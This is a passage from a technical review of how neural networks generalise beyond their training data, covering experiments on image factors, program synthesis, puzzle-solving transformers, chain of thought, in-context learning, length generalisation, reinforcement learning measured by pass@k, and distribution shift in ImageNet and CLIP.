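The colour labels may explain much of the difference. The ten colours are evenly spaced hues on a colour wheel, so colours 8 and 9, which were missing from the training set, look intermediate between colours 7 and 0. A network that interpolated by appearance would predict about 4.7 for colour 8 and 2.3 for colour 9. If it otherwise behaved like the imaginary model above, it would score about 0.47. The match with the network's actual score of 0.49 could be a coincidence, since that score varied widely between runs. Still, a value can be outside the range of the training labels even when its appearance is between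 familiar ones.

Schott and colleagues also trained a small network to return the true factor values when given those values instead of an image. It scored at least 0.996 on every test, including those with values beyond the training range, even though the test points were as far outside the hull of the factor values as in the image experiments. The network succeeded because the task had become linear, and networks of this kind extrapolate linearly. The failures on images therefore came from extracting the factors from pixels.

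The largest drops were on MPI3D. Computer-rendered versions of its images gave similar results, so the use of real photographs was not the cause.

### More combinations from the same number of images

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, varied the number of combinations a network sees in training to test how many it needs, which the earlier puzzles and images don't show. They trained convolutional networks to identify both the object in an image and the camera's viewing direction. One of their datasets has 15,000 rendered street scenes with five car models and five ranges of viewing angle, which make a grid of 25 combinations.

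They withheld five combinations, one in each row and column of the grid, and trained networks on growing selections of the other 20. The total number of training images stayed the same, so more combinations meant fewer images of each. As the number of training combinations increased, accuracy on the withheld combinations rose substantially, while accuracy on new images of the familiar ones fell somewhat. The same pattern appeared with toy vehicles photographed on a turntable and with handwritten digits in different positions and sizes.

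Hull membership can't explain the improvement from adding training combinations. If each car model and each range of angles has its own yes-or-no coordinate, a new combination is always outside the hull, because no string of binary digits lies in the convex hull of other such strings. The distance in these coordinates doesn't change either, since the nearest training combination always differs in exactly one factor. Viewing angles are ordered, so extra combinations could have supplied closer angles, but Madan and colleagues checked this and ruled it out as the cause. More plausibly, each added combination makes it harder to fit the training data with a rule that ties a car model to particular angles.

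Separate networks for the object and the viewpoint did much better on withheld combinations than a single network that shared its layers between the two tasks. The shared network did equally well or slightly better on familiar combinations. Doubling the shared network's width did not close the gap on withheld combinations, so the separate networks' advantage did not come from having more units.

Madan and colleagues attribute the advantage to specialised units. They scored each unit by

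√(selectivity × invariance).

For a unit that responds to a car model, selectivity is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is its average activity for its preferred model and b is its average for the others. Invariance is 1 minus the range of its activity for the preferred model across viewpoints. A unit with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, whose activity for its preferred model varies from 0.7 to 0.9, has selectivity 0.6, invariance 0.8 and a combined specialisation score of 0.69. Scores rose along with accuracy on withheld combinations, but this is a correlation, because the experiment did not change the units' specialisation directly.

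### Seven million programs

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) extends the method from images to programs and replaces hand-picked factors with measured distances. The models receive 1,000 input–output pairs from an unknown function of one number, x, and must write a program that computes it. Programs combine x with the four arithmetic operations, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root, using at most six operations. Voigt and colleagues enumerated all such programs and kept about 7 million that had enough valid outputs.

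The experiments used two distances between programs, one for structure and one for behaviour. The structural distance was computed by splitting each program's syntax tree into small overlapping pieces, compressing the counts of the pieces to 32 numbers, and rescaling the resulting vector to length 1. The behavioural distance was computed by running each program on evenly spaced inputs, standardising the outputs to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compressing them to 32 numbers. For example, (x + x) × x and x × x + x × x behave identically but have different structures, while exp(x) and log(x) have similar structures but behave very differently.

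Their first experiment tested a density shift, in which training and test programs share the same support but occur with different frequencies. They drew three training sets of a million programs each. One sampled evenly across distinct functions and included varied programs for them ("diverse"). The other two favoured programs with few close neighbours, in behaviour or in structure. The table shows pass@1, the percentage of problems a model solves in one attempt. A solution must give the correct output on all 1,000 inputs.

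| Training set | Diverse test | Varied-behaviour test | Varied-structure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Varied behaviour | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Varied structure | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

The model trained for varied behaviour lost about two thirds of its accuracy on the other two test sets, although the support was the same. Accuracy therefore depends on how frequent similar training examples are, as well as on being inside the support, which is consistent with the density claim. Diverse training gave stable scores of about 19%, but it scored much lower on the varied-behaviour test than the model trained for varied behaviour.

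The second experiment tested a support shift, in which the test programs come from a region with no training data. Voigt and colleagues found the median point of all programs and chose a radius around it that contained 80% of them. They trained models only on programs within the radius, then tested them on unseen programs from inside and outside it. They did this once for structure and once for behaviour.

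| Distance | Attempts | Within the radius (%) | Beyond the radius (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 1 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| Structure | 10 | 41.6 | 30.5 |
| Behaviour | 1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Behaviour | 10 | 35.9 | 36.6 |

Accuracy fell by almost a third for unfamiliar structures but did not fall for unfamiliar behaviours. Voigt and colleagues conclude that transformers can produce new behaviours from familiar structures but have difficulty inventing new structures. On tests outside a model's training distribution, solved problems were on average closer to the training data than unsolved ones, but there was virtually no difference on the diverse test set. The researchers describe generalization in these models as "fuzzy behavioral retrieval" from nearby training examples.

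### How far the program results reach

The structural lists all have length 1 as vectors, so they lie on a sphere, and no point on a sphere is a weighted average of other points on it. Every test program with a new list is therefore outside the training hull, even if it is within the radius. The fall from 18.8% to 13.0% is between two groups that are both outside the hull, so it supports the density claim rather than the hull claim.

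The scores beyond the two radii are almost identical, at 13.0% and 13.1%, so the contrast comes from the scores within the radius, where the model in the structure experiment did better. Voigt and colleagues don't report a model trained on both sides of the radius, which would show how hard the outer programs are in themselves. Without one, we can't know whether unfamiliar behaviours lower the score. If the outer programs are easier to learn, equal scores could hide a drop caused by the unfamiliar behaviours. The test sets are also small, at 1,000 programs each, so the difference between two scores near 13% has a sampling error of up to 1.5 percentage points.

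Their supplement repeats the experiments with only one program per function. The best pass@1 fell from 30.5% to 2.4%, which they attribute to the loss of alternative programs. But the training set was also ten times smaller, so the cause is unclear. Accuracy fell by 56% beyond the structural radius, but only from about 0.4% to 0.2%.

Voigt and colleagues used models with two to eight layers that wrote each program without intermediate reasoning. Within that range, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the computation doubled, but the structural gap did not close. They suggest that high scores on public coding tests often reflect interpolation among vast numbers of training examples. Their experiments can't establish this for large models, and they acknowledge that they did not test step-by-step reasoning. Many of the failed programs were also close to the right function, so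 a system that could check and revise its answers might correct them.

### Why one distance is not enough

The unchanged behavioural score is still a problem for any account in which accuracy depends on a single distance from the training data. The hull and density claims are usually about inputs, and in this task the input is the behaviour, while the structure describes the output the model has to produce. All the training behaviours lie inside a ball, and because a ball is convex, their hull does too. Every test behaviour beyond the ball's radius was therefore outside the hull, and these behaviours were also further from their nearest training neighbours. Both claims predict a drop in accuracy, but there was no measurable drop.

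One could reply that the behavioural distance is a poor measure. Standardising the outputs removes differences of scale, so x and x + x count as identical even though a model that confuses them fails the test. One could also reply that structural distance is the right measure. That would preserve the density claim as an explanation, but structural distance can't be used to screen a new problem in advance, because calculating it requires the program that the model is supposed to find.

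## Experiments with language models trained on known data

The hull and density claims are hard to test on commercial language models because developers keep the training texts secret, so outsiders cannot show that a question is new. Some researchers therefore train small models on data they generated themselves, as Voigt and colleagues did with programs. Others further train an existing model on tasks they control.

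### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest boards

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small GPT (the kind of transformer behind ChatGPT) on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. An algorithm solved a million random boards, and Bhatia wrote each solution as a string of tokens: 16 for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop at the end. The model learned to predict the next token in these strings. To play, it receives a new board and continues the string.

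The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, and on 2,996 it made exactly the moves the algorithm would have made. It can't have memorised them, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion solvable arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it played a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

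The model plays almost perfectly at the difficulties that were common in training, but much worse on easier boards. Bhatia attributes this to the rarity of easy boards. Only about one random board in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so the training set probably had none.

Hull membership can't explain this pattern. Every board has the same 16 symbols in a different order, so boards written as lists of numbers all have the same sum of squares and lie on a sphere. Every new board is therefore outside the training hull, whether it is hard or easy. The density claim explains the failures only under some measures of distance. The solved board is unusual only in how few moves it needs. If distance is the number of squares on which two boards differ, the solved board is on average exactly as close to random training boards as any other board is.

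The model had also seen many nearly solved boards, because every training solution passes through a board one move from completion. But these boards almost always came after dozens of moves, so the model could learn to finish those games without learning what to do when a game starts from the same board.

### Chain of thought on unseen combinations

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain of thought. This might help with new problems by breaking them into familiar steps. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this idea using two operations on short strings of letters. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In each problem, the model applies two operations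 in turn and writes the intermediate string before the answer.

Models trained from scratch got every problem right when the combination of operations had been in training. They got 0.01% of problems completely right when the combination had not been in training but both of its operations had, and none when the combination included an unseen operation.

| Training combinations | Test combination | Steps correct (%) | Answer correct (%) |
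|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100 | 0.01 |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100 | 0.01 |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0 | 100 |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0 | 100 |

Zhao and colleagues found that the models follow the most similar combination from training. In the last two rows, the steps are wrong but the answer is right, because the order of the two operations does not affect it. In the first two rows, the models get the first step right and the second wrong.

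They call chain of thought a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. But the rule the models learned also fits their training data. In the first row, every training problem that starts with a shift continues with a rotation, so "after a shift, rotate" fits the data as well as "follow the prompt". Madan and colleagues found that image networks handled held-out combinations better after training on more combinations, but the two operations here form only four combinations.

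The length tests have the same weakness. Models were trained only on four-letter strings, so the rule "write four letters" fit the training data perfectly. These models failed on strings of three or five letters, often by adding or dropping letters to produce four. Models trained on problems with one fixed number of steps also failed on problems with more or fewer steps. In the format tests, small changes to the prompt reduced accuracy. Inserting a token reduced it most, and changes to the letters or the operations mattered more than changes to the surrounding words.

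Adding only about 15 examples of the missing combination per 100,000 was generally enough for the models to learn it quickly. Zhao and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models depend on similar training examples. It also suggests that the models had already learned both operations and lacked only examples of how to combine them.

They support the experiments with a theorem of the form

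test error ≤ training error + 2B × TV + a sampling term,

where B is the largest possible loss and TV is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. If the test set contains only a held-out combination, the two distributions don't overlap and TV is 1. The limit is then at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, so it rules nothing out. It is also the same whether the operations in the new combination are familiar or not. The case against chain of thought therefore rests on the experiments.

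Zhao and colleagues found similar failures in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and in two existing models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them on the same kind of data. This partly answers the common objection that small models trained from scratch may not represent large ones. But commercial models also train on far more varied data, and training a larger network on the same two operations doesn't test the effect of that variety. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial tasks lack the diversity of natural language.

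### Learning a function from the prompt

Variety has a large effect on in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. In the standard experiment, the prompt lists several inputs of an unknown function with their outputs, then a new input whose output the model must predict.

In an early study, *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer on a mixture of two kinds of linear function. One kind used all 20 input features and the other used only two. Given 16 examples, the transformer predicted about as well on each kind as a model trained on that kind alone. It could therefore identify the kind of function with almost no loss in prediction accuracy.

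Yadlowsky and colleagues then trained a model on straight lines and cosine waves. It predicted both well, but made erratic predictions for a weighted average of a line and a wave. Such an average is inside the convex hull of the training functions by definition, so the model clearly failed inside the hull. Its predictions were reasonable when either the line or the wave dominated the average, which puts the average close to a training function. Both results fit the density claim. Similarly, the model handled moderately rare frequencies, but broke down on frequencies so extreme that only about 100 of a billion training examples would have had them.

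Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found that a model can escape this limit if its training tasks are diverse enough. Their tasks are linear functions of ten inputs,

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀,

where the squares of the weights sum to 1. Each task is therefore a point on a sphere. They drew the training tasks from a cap, which contains every point within some angle of a fixed pole, and trained models on caps from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere).

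With caps smaller than about 120°, the models were accurate only on tasks from the cap, and their errors grew outside it. With larger caps, they were about equally accurate everywhere, including near the opposite pole. The hull claim does not predict this, because all the tasks beyond the cap are outside its convex hull. The density claim does not predict it either, because with a 120° cap the furthest tasks are 60° from the nearest training task, yet the errors there were no larger than those just past the edge.

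In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere, so the missing region is smaller than one might expect from the angle. This can't fully explain the threshold, which was about the same in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%. The threshold also stayed the same for models with two, three or ten layers, but adding noise to the outputs raised it to about 135°.

Goddard and colleagues compared the models with the best possible predictor for the training distribution. That predictor is built on the assumption that the task comes from the cap, so it must fail on tasks outside. The models trained on wide caps succeeded outside because they had not learned this assumption. They behaved much like ordinary least squares, a standard method for fitting linear functions, which requires no assumption about where the task lies. The models trained on narrow caps did worse outside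 their cap, but they did better than least squares on tasks from inside it when the prompt was short.

Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of distinct training tasks from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on too few tasks memorised them and failed even on new tasks from the same cap. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap solved new tasks only from that cap. Models solved tasks from the whole sphere only when the training tasks were both numerous and spread widely enough.

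Diversity doesn't help with every kind of change. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill and others in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all their training tasks. Those training tasks never varied in the direction tested, whereas even a narrow cap contains tasks that vary in every direction. Marcus's training strings were restricted in a similar way, since their last digit was always 0. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity in terms of low-dimensional subspaces and proves that enough of it lets a model solve tasks from regions with zero training density. Its experiments with GPT-2 are consistent with the proof.

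### Longer inputs

Length generalisation means succeeding on inputs longer than those in training. According to *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), transformers trained from scratch achieve it on some algorithmic tasks but apparently not on most. On some of the others, they achieve it after a change to the learning setup. Distance from the training data can't explain these differences, because a model can cope with inputs twice as long on one task but fail on another.

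One cause is how the model encodes position. A transformer processes all the tokens of its input together, so it needs numbers that mark each token's position. Some models learn a separate list of numbers for each position. If no training text is longer than 20 tokens, the list for position 21 keeps its random starting values, as the weights from Marcus's constant digit did. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) identifies position encoding as an added difficulty for transformers.

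Addition shows why the type of position encoding matters. In 47 + 85, written without spaces, the units digits are three places apart, but in 347 + 285 they are four places apart. A model that has learned a separate distance for each length has no rule for longer numbers. Cho and others avoid this with "position coupling", which gives the same position number to digits with the same place value. The model can then add digits that share a position number, whatever the length. Zhao and colleagues summarise this work as showing that arithmetic generalises strongly only when the position encoding reflects the algorithm.

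Whether a model succeeds on strings longer than those in its training data also depends on the algorithm it uses. Suppose a transformer trained on strings of up to ten letters has to decide whether most letters in a string are A. It can do this by averaging over all the letters. A string with 600 As out of 1,000 gives an average of 0.6, the same as 6 out of 10, so the rest of the network receives a value that occurred in training. Now suppose it has to decide whether the number of As is even. Strings with 600 and 601 As out of 1,000 need opposite answers, but their averages are only 0.001 apart, and training on strings of up to ten letters never requires the network to distinguish averages that close.

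In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) prove that length generalisation occurs when shorter training inputs can simulate the model's internal behaviour on longer ones. They also give the first bounds on how long the training inputs must be. The required length increases with the complexity of the task and may be impractical for some tasks.

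Training on a related task can also help. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and Schwarzschild (2025) trained models on short examples of one task and longer examples of a similar one. The models then handled longer inputs in the first task. This worked for arithmetic, string transformations and mazes. The training examples of the first task had not become longer, so their distance from the test inputs can't account for the improvement. Models that transferred the ability tended to use the same attention heads (the parts of a transformer that combine information from different tokens) for both tasks.

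Recurrent models, which read one token at a time and update an internal state, need no position encoding and can in principle process inputs of any length, but they often fail on long ones. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* attributes these failures to internal states that the model never reached during training. This is close to the density claim, except that distance is measured between internal states instead of inputs.

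### Whether reinforcement learning adds skills

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model generates several solutions, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The model learns only from its own output, so it isn't obvious that training can give it new abilities.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, they generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

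pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model after different amounts of reinforcement learning. Omni-MATH contains olympiad problems. The models trained on 2,000 of them, and the Omni-MATH scores are for 821 others. MATH500 is an easier set from a different source.

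| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt (%) | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts (%) | MATH500, 1 attempt (%) | MATH500, 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training greatly improved the model's success rate on the first attempt, but after 450 steps the model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than the base model did. To see how both can happen, suppose the base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, which gives it a 92% chance of solving each within 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and cuts it to zero on the other, its average success rate rises from 1% to 45% on a single attempt but falls from 92% to 50% over 256 attempts.

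Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, one base model solved 23 within its allowed attempts. The version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. But a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Comparing models by the share of problems they solve within k attempts (pass@k) can therefore detect new abilities when training adds them.

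The evidence that reinforcement learning shrinks the set of solvable problems is less uniform than the paper suggests. In its comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models solved slightly more MATH500 problems than the base model with 256 attempts, and three did so on the new Omni-MATH problems. The differences were at most 1.2 percentage points. Coverage, the share of problems solved with many attempts, changed little in most of these results and fell clearly only with longer training.

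Lucky guesses are another complication. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer 64% of the time in the 1,024 attempts used for that test. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, the base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. Results were similar on coding problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

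The claim that the base model limits the trained one is also ambiguous. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so no solution is strictly outside its support. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Pass@k measures whether the base model finds one within a realistic number of attempts. In their conference slides, Yue and colleagues limit the conclusion to current open methods and report that a preliminary check on Magistral-medium, then a near-frontier model, gave the same result.

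*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It reports that models learning to predict the results of string transformations acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by composing old ones. Later experiments suggest that this depends on whether the training includes any compositions.

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), He, Li and colleagues trained models on operations such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. They trained one version on single operations and another on sequences of them. Both versions were trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested on problems of length up to 30. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but gave little or no improvement on mixed sequences, whereas training on sequences improved both.

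The second version had more practice because each sequence contains several operations, but that can't be the main reason for its advantage. In the hardest task, which required combining results from separate branches, all versions were almost perfect on single operations. Yet the accuracy of the version trained on single operations still fell to nearly zero on the full task as problems grew longer. He and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with training on written solutions. Training on written solutions worked well at the training lengths, but its accuracy fell much more sharply on longer problems than that of reinforcement learning.

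Other studies found much the same:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but usually failed on problems that needed two of them together. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. Compared with training on the original problems, this raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.
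- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five arithmetic problems worked well if the model had already trained on worked examples with two parts. Without those examples it brought no improvement, although the model could solve the parts separately.

*Select and Improve* acknowledges that the last result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' claim. One possible reason is that the models differ in how often they compose skills correctly by chance. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a correct solution that the model never produces, and a few worked examples may be enough for the model to start producing such solutions.

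The form of the composition matters as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models succeeded with more numbers than in training and with unseen arrangements of the operations. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)). A model writes from left to right, so in a right-nested expression like this one it must write "a −" before the part that the rest depends on.

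Pass@k can make the same improvement look like better sampling or a new skill, depending on the length of the problem. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time. It solves a ten-step problem about once in 1,024 attempts, so it has a 22% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. It solves a thirty-step problem about once in a billion attempts, so it will almost certainly fail within 256. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model solves the ten-step problem 90% of the time and the thirty-step problem 74% of the time. By the pass@256 test, the first problem was already within the base model's reach and the second is new, even though every step improved equally. On a benchmark such as MATH500, the base model already solves 96% of problems within 256 attempts, so few problems remain that could reveal a new skill.

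## Image classifiers on naturally shifted photographs

Researchers test image classifiers on new photographs of the same classes from another source, place or style, and measure how much accuracy changes. They call this change in the photographs a natural distribution shift. In a synthetic shift, a program adds blur or noise to existing test images. Researchers can't control exactly what is new about each photograph, as they can with generated images, and they usually don't know how far the new photographs are from the training set. The tests can still show whether accuracy collapses or declines in a regular way.

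### Rebuilding ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar upload period, and paid crowd workers to select the ones that showed each class. Classifiers from a decade of research were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 set.

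One suspicion was that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images over the years. In that case the newest models should have lost the most, but they generally lost the least. Straight lines fitted the results well:

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

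These slopes are evidence against a sharp edge. Suppose that all the old test images lie inside some region set by the training data, that a share q of the new ones lie outside it, and that every model can only guess there. Then

new accuracy = (1 − q) × old accuracy + q × accuracy of guessing.

The predicted slope is 1 − q, which is less than 1, so the best models would lose the most, but the measured slopes are greater than 1. Better models could have wider reliable regions, but since these models learned from the same training images, the region would then depend on the model and not just on the hull of the images.

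Recht and colleagues offer a simple alternative, as an illustration rather than a proven explanation. Each image has a difficulty t, each model has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − t), where Φ is the bell-curve probability used earlier. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

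If we apply the inverse of Φ to the accuracies, each model's result on one test set is a linear function of its result on the other. For example, suppose σ = 0 and μ rises from 0 to 0.5, so that every image becomes slightly harder without crossing a boundary. The accuracy of a model with skill 1 then falls from 84% to 69%, while that of a model with skill 2 falls only from 98% to 93%.

The choice of photographs had a large effect on difficulty. Recht and colleagues built three correctly labeled ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates, choosing photographs by the share of workers who had selected each one. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the photographs that workers selected most often, 3.2 points lower on those that at least 70% had selected, and 11.8 points lower on a set that imitated the original's selection rates.

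Photographs that fewer workers select may be unusual ones with few similar training images, which would fit the density claim, but Recht and colleagues didn't measure similarity to the training set. Selection rates can't fully explain the lower accuracy, because the hardest set had almost the same average rate (73%) as the original (71%).

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested whether the regular drop in accuracy occurred only on rebuilt test sets. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on ordinary test images against its accuracy on shifted ones, after applying the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, Φ, to both accuracies. For 219 models tested on the rebuilt ImageNet, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation. For satellite images, a straight line explained 98.4%. The satellite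 models were trained on images from 2002 to 2013, and their shifted accuracy was measured on images from 2016 to 2018 in the world region where they performed worst.

On CIFAR-10, logistic regression, nearest-neighbour classifiers and models trained on random samples of 1% to 80% of the training images all fell on the same line as deep networks. More data from the same source raised accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images, which fits the density claim, but the gain on shifted images was no larger than expected from the gain on ordinary ones.

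In most of the experiments, a classifier's accuracy on the old distribution closely predicted its accuracy on the new one, even when the two accuracies were far apart. This is far more regular than the theory requires. Standard guarantees, like the limit on test error that Zhao and colleagues used, ensure only that the two accuracies differ by no more than the distance between the two distributions. If the distance is 0.3 and the old accuracy is 80%, the new accuracy can be anything from 50% to 100%.

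Estimating the line directly requires labelled images from the new source. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead uses a related pattern in how often pairs of models give the same answer, a measurement that needs no labels.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one task, models look for tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from the new one. For animal photographs from automatic cameras that were not in the training data, the line explained 88% of the variation among models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54% among the others. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern.

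*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the correlation can become negative, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. Wrong labels in the training data, combined with many features that are irrelevant to the answer, are enough to cause this. A model can use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, and it then makes errors when those features change. A regular decline is therefore common under natural shifts but not guaranteed.

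### Why CLIP was more robust

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) was the first well-known model to score far above the ImageNet line. It learned by matching 400 million web images to their captions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a duck", and picks the best match. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP models lost about 6 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test, whereas most ImageNet models lost about 12.

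To separate robustness from general accuracy, researchers use

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy the line predicts.

On the ImageNet line above, a model that scores 75% on the old test should score about 63% on the new one. If it scores 69% instead, its effective robustness is 6 points.

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness. They ruled out the size of the training set because earlier work had found that training on random subsets of the same data changes accuracy but not effective robustness. To test the captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. CLIP models trained on these images and captions were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same images with class labels. Varying the text used for classification in over a hundred ways didn't explain the robustness either, and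 other models trained on ImageNet with similar matching objectives gained little or no robustness.

The remaining possible explanation for CLIP's robustness was the choice of training images. Fang and colleagues first trained a network, without captions, on 15 million Flickr images known to make CLIP-trained models more robust. They then taught it the ImageNet classes using labels found by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted images, close to CLIP's 37.9% and 19.9%. Captions had helped mainly by letting researchers use a varied collection without labelling it by hand.

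This finding doesn't show whether the better images helped the model learn features that work in new settings or simply included pictures like those in the tests.

### Removing the most similar images

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested the second possibility directly, using LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. It measured the similarity of two pictures by comparing their representations in an existing CLIP model. A similarity of 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

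Accuracy rose with a test image's similarity to its nearest training image, as the density claim predicts. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, CLIP correctly classified 35% of sketches whose nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with near-duplicates in the training set. But this correlation doesn't show that similarity improves accuracy, since sketches of common objects in standard poses may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have close matches online.

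They therefore retrained CLIP after deleting, for each test sketch, every LAION image closer to it than the closest ImageNet training image. This removed about 8 million of 201 million images. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%. CLIP's advantage on sketches shrank from roughly 36 points to 31, so the most similar images accounted for only about 15% of the original advantage.

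On a second test set, ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions, the same procedure reduced accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. For three other test sets (the rebuilt ImageNet, objects in unusual positions, and photographs chosen because an earlier network got them wrong), LAION was no closer to the test images than ImageNet was. Removing the closest images changed accuracy on these three sets by less than half a percentage point.

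These results show that distance to the nearest training image can't explain most of CLIP's robustness, but they are weaker evidence against the density claim in general. The procedure made the nearest image equally distant in both training sets, but LAION could still have had many more images just beyond that distance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues left the effects of density and diversity for later work. They also pointed out that removing sketches of dogs leaves sketches of cats. The retrained model could have learned what sketches look like from sketches of other animals and what dogs look like from photographs, in which case a sketch of a dog would be a held-out combination.

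### Removing a whole style

In a 2024 follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed sketches of cats as well. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, then used these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest. They set the thresholds strictly enough that about 98% of the images assigned to a category belonged there. At least 6.4% of the images left after the 2023 removal were renditions.

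They then trained CLIP on 57 million images, almost all photographs, and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. The table shows average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
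| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

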